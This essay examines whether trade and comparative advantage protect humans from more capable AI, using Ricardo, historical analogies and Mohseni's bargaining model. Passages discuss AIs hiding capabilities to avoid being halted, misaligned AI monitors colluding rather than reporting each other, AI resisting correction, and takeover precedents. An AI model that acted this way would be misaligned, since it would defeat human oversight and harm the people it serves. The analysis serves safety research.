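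Action by the weaker side worked where the stronger side had some reason to give way. Britain resumed its presents after the war of 1763 because it wanted to avoid another expensive war. The Tlaxcalans won their protest of the 1780s against the Spanish Crown, which had a long habit of hearing petitions.

Protective measures could also provoke the stronger side, as Asaf's battalions did. Less visible measures were safer. Hawaii's treaty of 1876 did not require the islands to stop growing their own food. More food crops would have left ordinary people less exposed when the price of sugar fell, though they would not have saved the planters' market or stopped American troops in 1893.

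## Whether trade can protect humans from more capable AI

Hunters around Hudson Bay traded for generations with a much richer partner and could still live without it. Some people hope that trade will protect humans in a similar way, even if AI becomes better than people at every task, because both sides would gain from trading and so would want to continue. The main argument for this hope is comparative advantage, an idea that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817.

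### What comparative advantage requires

In Ricardo's example, Portugal can make both cloth and wine with less labour than England.

| | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 hours | 120 hours | 220 hours |
| Portugal | 90 hours | 80 hours | 170 hours |

England gives up 1.2 units of cloth for each unit of wine it makes, while Portugal gives up about 0.9. In the time each country needs to make one unit of each good, England could instead make 2.2 units of cloth, and Portugal 2.125 units of wine. If they then swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country has as much of one good as before and more of the other. England is worse at making both goods, but it has a comparative advantage in cloth because it gives up less wine per unit of cloth than Portugal does.

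England gains partly because it can refuse a bad deal. If Portugal asks too much for its wine, England can go back to making its own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the argument depends on this freedom, and on neither side being able to take what the other has. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he should still give the Portuguese the work they were relatively good at, but whether they lived well would depend on what he wanted.

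The essay responded to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that comparative advantage didn't keep horses out of glue factories or let Native Americans keep their land. Unlike horses, many Native nations were free to refuse a trade. Europeans gained by trading with them, but settlers who wanted farmland could gain more by taking it.

### Smith on well-paid human work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for an hour of medicine means losing $2,000 of engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the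 AI for engineering and have the human see the patients.

This works because computing power is scarce and humans don't need it to do their own work. Smith doesn't think making much more computing power would change the result, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

Smith made an exception for resources that both humans and AI need, especially energy. If energy were the only limit on computing power, AI owners might bid up its price until other people couldn't afford food. He thought this unlikely, because chip factories are very expensive to build and governments would probably step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he gave the exception more weight and called for legal limits on data centres, so that AI could not take too much of the land and energy people need. With such limits, the law would protect people's living standards, and comparative advantage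 would only help decide which jobs they did.

Horses show why the exception matters. In Smith's account, they were displaced because city land and human effort were more profitable in other uses. Farm horses also needed land to grow their feed. A horse always had a comparative advantage in some task, but that didn't make its work worth its feed. *Why I’m worried about job loss* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their current wages.

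### Wages and the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what people would earn if AI could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing without limit. He found that wages would approach the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If $30 of computing can do an hour of someone's work, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than $30 for the hour.

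Humans would be unlikely to grow rich by specialising in some essential kind of work, though Ricardo's example might suggest they could. The amount of work humans can do is roughly fixed, so their specialty would hold back the rest of the economy as it grew, and using computing for that work too would become profitable. Only work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or live performance, might stay entirely human, and it would pay less than automating it would cost.

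Labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then account for about one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. Some of them could always withdraw into a zone without advanced AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much. This zone is humans' no-interaction baseline. The proof requires that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs scarce land or energy, it has to compete with the AI economy for them, and wages can fall below their old level. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both and that people would still own them,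 but owning land helps people only if nobody can take it from them.

An article on Econlib argues that computing probably can't keep getting cheaper for long. By its calculation, transistors can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide. That limits how small the parts of a chip can get, but not how many chips factories can make.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) finds this comparison misleading. She roughly estimates that a million ants eat $3 of food a day and could clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5. They could also clear pipes and mend things in places that people can't reach. We couldn't get most of these services by force, and Grace thinks we don't buy them because we can't tell ants what we want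 or that we would pay for it.

AI can communicate with us, so trade may be possible despite great differences in power. But AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas humans can't do everything ants can. Grace points out that even a creature without useful skills can offer to move out of the way. That offer is worth something only while removing the creature by force would take more effort than trading with it.

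### Mohseni's model

Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) combines need, force and care for humans in a single bargaining model. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and AI getting the rest. The model gives AI preferences, but these describe only what it reliably does, not whether it has feelings.

The human payoff is

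1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI raises s to 5, humans can reach the same payoff with a fifth of the resources. Mohseni calls the share that restores the baseline x_h, so here x_h = 0.2.

AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources. Humans get a share x of the resources, and a share of at least x̄ keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get that much, AI produces κ(1 − x). If they get less, it produces a fraction θ of that amount. θ therefore measures AI's independence, from 0, when it can achieve nothing without humans, to 1, when it doesn't need them.

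Suppose first that AI has no alignment, meaning it doesn't care how humans fare. With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. If it gives humans x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is above x_h, and x must also be at least x̄. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The table uses κ = 100, s = 5 and x̄ = 0.05.

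| Independence θ | AI's output alone | Largest share it can give without losing | Human payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Exchange fails once θ reaches 0.8, because AI then gains nothing by giving humans the fifth of output they need. AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies AI's output equally with and without humans. An extremely capable AI that still needed people could therefore be a better partner than a much weaker one that didn't.

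Humans may not get a mutually beneficial deal even when one is possible. As in Nash's theory, the division depends on what each side gets if bargaining fails. If failure would halve humans' old payoff, to 0.316, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than that, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A mutually beneficial deal was possible without alignment in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

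Competition between AIs would help humans, much as competition from French traders raised fur prices on Hudson Bay. But an unaligned AI would offer at most a share of 1 − θ for human cooperation. If θ is 0.9, humans would get no more than 0.1, half the share they need, even if competition were fierce.

### Threats and alignment

Humans would have a second source of leverage if they could hurt AI when bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this harm with γ, AI's loss from conflict as a fraction of the most it could produce. A fully independent AI without alignment would accept a deal that left humans above their baseline only if γ exceeded x_h.

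Suppose humans can destroy 3 units of AI's output. If κ is 10, γ is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 humans need for the threat to protect them. If κ rises to 100 and humans can still destroy only 3 units, γ falls to 0.03 and the threat no longer protects them. Even when the threat works, the relationship isn't a mutualism, because AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

Once neither need nor fear gives AI a reason to leave humans enough, they depend on its alignment. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight α in AI's payoff and AI's own goal a weight 1 − α. A fully independent AI that leaves humans x_h gives up κx_h of its goal, and humans gain b_H, their baseline payoff of 0.632. For AI to consider this worthwhile, α must be at least

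κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With x_h = 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 (2/2.632) when κ is 10 and 0.97 (20/20.632) when κ is 100. This minimum follows from the definition of mutualism, however the two sides bargain. AI needs slightly more alignment if it has all the bargaining power.

| Capability κ | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
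| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

AI might also care about a measure that only partly tracks human welfare, such as a score people give it. Suppose α is 0.9, but only half of that measure varies with human welfare. AI would then bargain as if α were 0.82.

### Promises during the transition

In a two-period extension of the model, humans can halt the transition after the first period. If they let it continue, AI may become more independent and gain bargaining power, and the two sides bargain again. Humans halt the transition when they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the current one, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. This is the same commitment problem, except that the declining side stops its partner's rise instead of fighting. If AI could commit in advance to a later split, humans would never halt a transition that could benefit both sides.

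Partial alignment can make this problem worse. In one example, where κ rises from 2 to 100, Mohseni considers 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65 per cent of them if the AI's alignment, α, is 0, in 86 per cent if it is 0.8, in 43 per cent if it is 0.99 and in none once it reaches 0.998. The share is higher at 0.8 than at 0 because the partly aligned AI gives humans such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose later.

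Humans also need to know how capable AI has become. Mohseni proves that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs would hide their ability, whether aligned or misaligned, as long as hiding it was easy enough and highly capable AIs weren't too common. So catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Japan had a similar reason not to reveal its strength to Russia before 1904.

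### Competition among AI variants

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an aligned AI may have to compete with variants that care less about humans. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a of its resources, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread faster than aligned ones if their expected loss, σq, is less than x_a.

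For example, suppose aligned variants leave humans 0.2 and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. With a penalty of 30 per cent, a misaligned variant loses 0.15 on average. This is less than the 0.2 it keeps by giving humans nothing, so it spreads. With a penalty of 50 per cent, it loses 0.25 on average and dies out.

The second penalty can still fail if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report each other. With these numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 20 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni also finds that one well-aligned AI can't protect humans for long by giving generously, because AIs that give less keep more resources, so the generous one's share of the total shrinks.

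Natural selection is only a partial guide here because developers choose which systems to copy. Mohseni also counts developers' decisions to retire a system as a penalty. As long as people make these choices and can recognise misalignment, they have something like a breeder's control over AI.

### Which people keep leverage

Even if AI depends on humans, it may not depend on any particular group of them. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. A group does better if it is the only source of something AI needs, or if the suppliers bargain together.

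Mohseni considers a case where 5 per cent of people control an essential input, such as computing hardware, and κ is 100. This group needs no alignment to stay above its baseline until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap at θ = 0.5 comes from Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. Without those differences, everyone else would need no alignment at θ = 0.5 either.

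People who control the supplies AI needs could use their leverage for their own benefit, as Hawaii's planters did. Everyone else would then depend on how this group treated them.

### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni proves these results for the model, and each applies in practice only if the real world meets its conditions. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that as AI grows more capable it will become independent of humans, gain bargaining power and have less to fear from conflict, while humans will have more to lose. Independence seems plausible if AI can do all human work and robots can build and supply chip factories. But if new work for humans keeps appearing, θ may never come close to 1, and trade could continue to benefit both sides.

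The claim that AI would need almost perfect alignment also depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable. This means that, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources must grow without limit compared with the value humans would get from that unit. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might meet this condition, but one whose goal is to run a particular railway safely might not.

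If the value of resources to AI stays at its level when κ is 1, the minimum alignment needed in the example is only 0.24, however capable the AI becomes. When Mohseni repeated the parameter search with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability, the median alignment needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51 in the cases where AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans had much to lose from conflict. All these figures depend on how we choose to measure human and AI payoffs, so an alignment of 0.97 doesn't mean that an AI is 97 per cent of the way to being safe.

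Growth could also make humans much easier to satisfy. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 5 to 50, humans need only 2 per cent of the resources and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. This is a good reply to the claim that the alignment needed must approach 1. Growth doesn't help if AI is fully independent, has no alignment and fears no conflict, because the AI would still lose by leaving humans that 2 per cent. Even with excellent technology, a person also needs some minimum of land, food and energy to live.

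### Contracts and property for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans could reduce the risk of conflict with AIs by letting them make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can turn it off or reprogram it if the AI's goals don't match the company's. A capable AI with different goals would have reason to resist, which would give humans more reason to act first. Each side might then attack even though both would prefer peace.

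Ordinary trade has a similar problem when nobody can enforce a deal. In one of their examples, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if both keep their word, and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps its word, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If a court can make the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, and both prefer to keep the deal.

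Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract can directly ban a war between humans and AI, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. They propose many smaller deals instead, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. Attacking would then mean losing all the gains from future deals. Suppose trade brings an AI 2 units more each year than it could get without trade, and it values each year's gain at 0.9 times the previous year's. Future trade is then worth 20 units to it, so it wouldn't start a war to gain 15. If the yearly gain falls to 0.5, future trade is worth only 5, so it would start the war.

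This argument works best while AI still needs much of what humans supply, and Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from us. Property rights might make AIs independent of us sooner, because an AI that could own things could buy its own data centres and power plants. Hawaii's sugar trade also casts doubt on Salib and Goldstein's claim that trade avoids the fear of a rising power because it creates new wealth. Sugar created a great deal of wealth in Hawaii but still made the kingdom more dependent on the United States.

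### Law before shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson thinks we should worry less about what AI wants and more about whether it shares an acceptable system of law with us. He compares our situation to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and mostly needs neighbours who respect property rights. In his view, if robots get what they want by trading, what they want shouldn't matter much.

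Whether an AI would obey the law depends partly on whether it would gain from stealing. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* assumes that an AI would take a person's property if the property was worth more to the AI than the cost of stealing it plus what the person could produce with it. So even people who produced almost nothing could be safe if theft was costly enough.

Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* gives reasons why trade might protect humans. If a society agrees to rob or enslave one weak group, every other small group has to worry about being next. The victims may also fight back, and many others may depend on them or care about them. This could apply to AIs, since older models that rob or enslave humans may fear the same treatment from newer models.

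The comparison with retirement leaves out some of what protects old people. They can vote, they have younger relatives, and most workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. People who change the law can also take away the protection it gives, as happened to Indian princes under Dalhousie. Mohseni accepts that law would protect humans if it still bound AI after humans had lost their leverage. But if another AI enforces the law, that AI's alignment matters, and designing AI to obey the law is already a kind of alignment.

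### An AI that leaves humans alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive or escape from people, because they could pursue their goals openly. Mohseni also credits Barnett with arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Similarly, plants that gave up their fungi didn't go on to control them.

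Mohseni agrees that if AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, failed bargaining would end the mutualism but leave humans no worse off than if they had never traded with AI. They would be worse off only if AI wanted resources they need. It might get those resources without attacking, by outbidding humans for land or electricity. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing if AI's goals are modest or it can find plenty of resources elsewhere.

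People may want the power to correct AI as well as a comfortable life. Mohseni shows that an AI with all the bargaining power might need some alignment to accept human correction, even if its goals are modest. Suppose humans value correction and comfort equally, and the AI expects to achieve all of its goal if nobody interferes. If full human control would give humans a 50 per cent chance of correcting the AI, its alignment, α, has to be at least 0.5 for it to accept. If correction were certain to work, α would have to be at least 0.67, because the AI would lose more by accepting.

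### Conditional mutualism

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) offers a more hopeful model, "conditional mutualism under governance". Its equations describe how humans and AI affect each other physically, psychologically and socially. Each side supplies things the other needs, conflict harms the relationship, and governance helps stabilise it. In the simulations, suitable governance led to high levels of coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, lock the two sides into a relationship with few benefits, or hold back AI's development.

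These results don't contradict Mohseni's, because Chakraborty studies what governance can do when humans and AI supply each other's needs, and Mohseni studies what happens when AI stops needing humans. Chakraborty's model gives a reason to want good governance, but it is no evidence that humans could enforce it against a much stronger AI.

### Using leverage while it lasts

Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period when humans still have leverage. One is to set up ways of binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition, because terms negotiated later will reflect AI's greater bargaining power. However, AI may learn to get around whatever arrangement is meant to bind it.

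Another way to protect humans is for them to keep the ability to impose losses on AI. This could work even after AI stops needing them, but a capable AI might try to remove the threat before it grew, as the East India Company did with Awadh's frontier battalions.

Two of the recommendations concern oversight. Humans shouldn't decide whether to halt AI based on capability alone, since that rewards AIs for hiding what they can do. They should also make the expected penalty for a misaligned variant at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to humans, and use monitors from outside the AI population. Relying on outside monitors could be hard, because people may be too slow to check very large numbers of AIs without help from other AIs.

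Mohseni also wants people who regulate computing to consider who benefits from controlling it, because a small group could stay safe while everyone else lost out. Finally, Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI depends on humans for labour, chips and power. Capability tests don't measure this, and in the model AI's independence determines when mutually beneficial exchange stops being possible.

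## Signs of dependence between humans and AI today

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is enough for a rough version of the tracking that Mohseni recommended. In 2026 AI still depended on people far more than people depended on AI. The gap was narrowing fastest in AI research, which determines how capable the next systems will be.

### How much AI still needs people

By May 2026, Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that by August Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and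 development, up from 1 per cent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of this research and development, but did none of the measured work entirely alone.

AI's share of the code overstates its independence. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and checking it takes the other half. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the project takes

0.5 / 8 + 0.5 = 0.56

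of the old time, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Instant writing would still only double the speed. The Next Web reports that people's checking had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The people who do the checking have more leverage than their small share of the code suggests, because the project stops if they do.

METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models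 are included. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress would slow from twice the old pace to about 1.2 times that pace without AI, and would soon stop without people. So even in the field where AI has advanced furthest, losing the humans would do more damage than losing the AI.

That may not stay true for long. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, Cotra (2026) of METR, giving a personal opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as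 a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously called it plausible that Anthropic had passed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

Outside software, AI depends on people almost completely. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Robots do much of the repetitive work in a chip factory, but people still repair the machines, put up the buildings and connect the power lines. If all these people stopped working, most data centres would probably fail within weeks, and nobody would replace the chips. An AI that wrote all its own code could still score close to zero on Mohseni's measure of independence.

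### How much people need AI

Most people managed without AI assistants until a few years ago, and many could still return to something like that. Use also varies widely between countries. Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it only 0.2 times as much.

Even heavy users may not depend on AI very deeply yet. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, the company's staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. About 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If Claude disappeared, they would lose those extra tasks but could presumably still do their old jobs. METR asked 349 technical workers by what factor AI tools had raised the value of their work. The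 median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, though METR doubts that the real gain is so large.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics where AI had begun to help doctors spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, patients may still do better overall while the AI works, but they would do worse than before if it failed.

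Users can usually switch suppliers, because several companies sell models of similar ability and some publish models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. This competition should help keep prices down for users, just as competition between French and English traders at Hudson Bay got hunters more for their furs. But the hunters could also live without any trader, whereas a firm that has stopped training junior programmers might change its AI supplier in an afternoon and still be unable to do without AI.

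### When unequal AI agents bargain for people

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled without human help.

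The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent used Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which run counted or how the runs differed until they had completed a survey.

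People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, roughly 13 and 12 per cent of the average price of about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

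The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. But a difference in ability was enough to worsen the terms, even though the weaker agents weren't working against their users. Both sides probably still gained from most deals, which made the loss easy to miss. Hunters at York Factory could compare what the French and the English paid, but a person with a single agent can't make that comparison unless another agent tries to sell the same thing.

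In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had various models negotiate over consumer products and also found that some got much better results than others. Some agents overspent their budgets. The customers were imaginary, so *Project Deal* is better evidence about whether real people notice a loss.

### Who has leverage now

AI systems have little recognised power, because companies own them. Those companies, chip makers and governments have much more leverage. The United States, for example, restricts which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

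Most people don't control anything that scarce. Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* describes a fear that AI companies are becoming "silicon sovereigns" that take power from governments. It also describes poorly paid workers in Kenya and Colombia who help prepare data for these companies. AI developers need that work but can easily find other people to do it, so no individual worker has much leverage.

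Some companies have also made commitments that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list that includes $500 billion of deals for computing power and a team designing Anthropic's own chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called these ordinary business, which is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith. But Hawaii's sugar mills were also ordinary business, and they gave the planters a strong reason to accept American terms that harmed the rest of the kingdom.

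Developers also control much of the evidence about AI's progress, so the public has trouble judging how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it might help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that anyone who looks only at public models could reasonably miss the acceleration, because the companies have stronger unreleased models.

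Even AI developers can't personally check everything their agents do. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action in advance. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A billion decisions a month is almost 400 a second, so people can have checked only a tiny fraction themselves. The company's control over these agents therefore depends on how well the automatic screening works.

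### When governments and firms stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever tries to seize it. People influence the economy and the state deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also without trying, because neither can run without their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and roughly 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

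If AI replaces workers, people lose wages and therefore much of their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to oppose laws that would slow the change. Each firm also has to keep up with competitors that have handed more decisions to AI, so managers may continue handing over decisions even if they dislike where this leads.

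Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people might remain comfortable while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions, roughly like the riding horses people still kept after tractors replaced farm horses. Wages and consumption could look healthy for years, so we would also need to measure who makes the decisions. In the more severe one, AI might outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

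They also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them. Similarly, horse breeders bred fewer foals while American farms still relied mainly on horses. By analogy, a fall in the number of trainees would be an earlier warning than a fall in employment.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect their people because they don't need them to be productive. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to be tempted to do the same. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's work. Schools cost it 5, and without them the revenue from work would fall by a tenth. Closing the schools would save 5 and lose 8. If AI later provides 90 of the 100 and people's work only 10, closing them would still save 5 but lose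 only 1. A government that cared only about revenue would then close them.

Real governments care about more than revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still spends heavily on its people. But Norway's voters still work and pay taxes, and voters in an economy run by AI might not. Researchers also disagree about whether resource wealth makes countries less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no sign that it did. Other researchers think it has done so since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. The comparison is a good reason to worry about incentives, but it doesn't show that democracies would abandon their citizens.

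*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. This is an important weakness because AI still depends heavily on human society. If millions of people lost their incomes and governments began to fail, companies might struggle to build chip factories and power stations. Such a crisis could stop AI from becoming independent, but people would suffer in it too.

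In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly. They think the pace of those effects depends more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence doesn't contradict this, because much of it concerns tasks with clear answers.

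If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people have longer to use their leverage. But delay alone wouldn't secure good terms, because in Fearon's model the side losing power ends up with poor terms even when the shift is slow. People would have to use the extra time to build institutions that still protect them once AI needs them less, and Kapoor and colleagues do call for institutional reform.

### Why the risk from today's models may be low

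Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

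This was a fairly brief review of the company's internal report, and the reviewers had less access than METR had for its November study. It means that the main protection could weaken as the models improve, though it doesn't show that the models are hostile. In 1690 the East India Company was no threat to the Mughal emperor, who had just beaten it, and he could learn little from its good behaviour then about how it would act once it had Bengal's revenue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year.

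### How well the old cases fit AI

Humans design AI and decide which systems to copy and which to retire, whereas nobody in India or Hawaii designed the foreign power that took over. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) liken this selection of AI systems to domestication. In response to the argument that natural selection will make AIs selfish and hungry for power, they say developers can select for docility as breeders do, even in a competitive market. They agree that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

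This is a strong reason not to treat AI as just another empire. But breeders select for what they can observe, and other traits may come with it. Chicken breeders who selected for fast growth also got lame birds. Developers who reward answers that people like may similarly get an AI that is good at pleasing people, whatever else it does. An AI may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, which a horse couldn't do when a breeder tested its temper. As AI does more of the research, it takes over some of the breeder's work, so Claude's rising share of research leadership is a more important sign than its share of the code.

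*What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (Jarrahi and Ahalt, 2024) compares AI to a horse and humans to its rider. The rider lets the horse make some decisions but keeps the reins, and each adapts to the other. This is sensible advice for working with an AI that plans less well than its user, but a poor forecast, because horses never became better planners than their riders, as AI might. If human workers are instead compared to the farm horses that tractors replaced, the history suggests that AI could replace them rather than become their partner.

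Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that small groups of conquerors took over large societies with only moderate advantages in technology and experience, partly by exploiting local divisions. Disease helped the Spaniards in the Americas, so he also included Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without that help. Kokotajlo inferred that AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over either.

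The point about local allies applies best to AI, since some people might gain by helping an AI against others. Lobo makes a similar point about native peoples who found it useful to work with colonisers. But the conquistadors came looking for wealth and land, whereas an AI's goals depend on how developers train it. The Aztecs also couldn't reach Spain, while every large data centre stands in a country whose government can cut off its power, at least for now. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding how a capable AI might exploit human divisions than for judging whether today's systems could survive a conflict.

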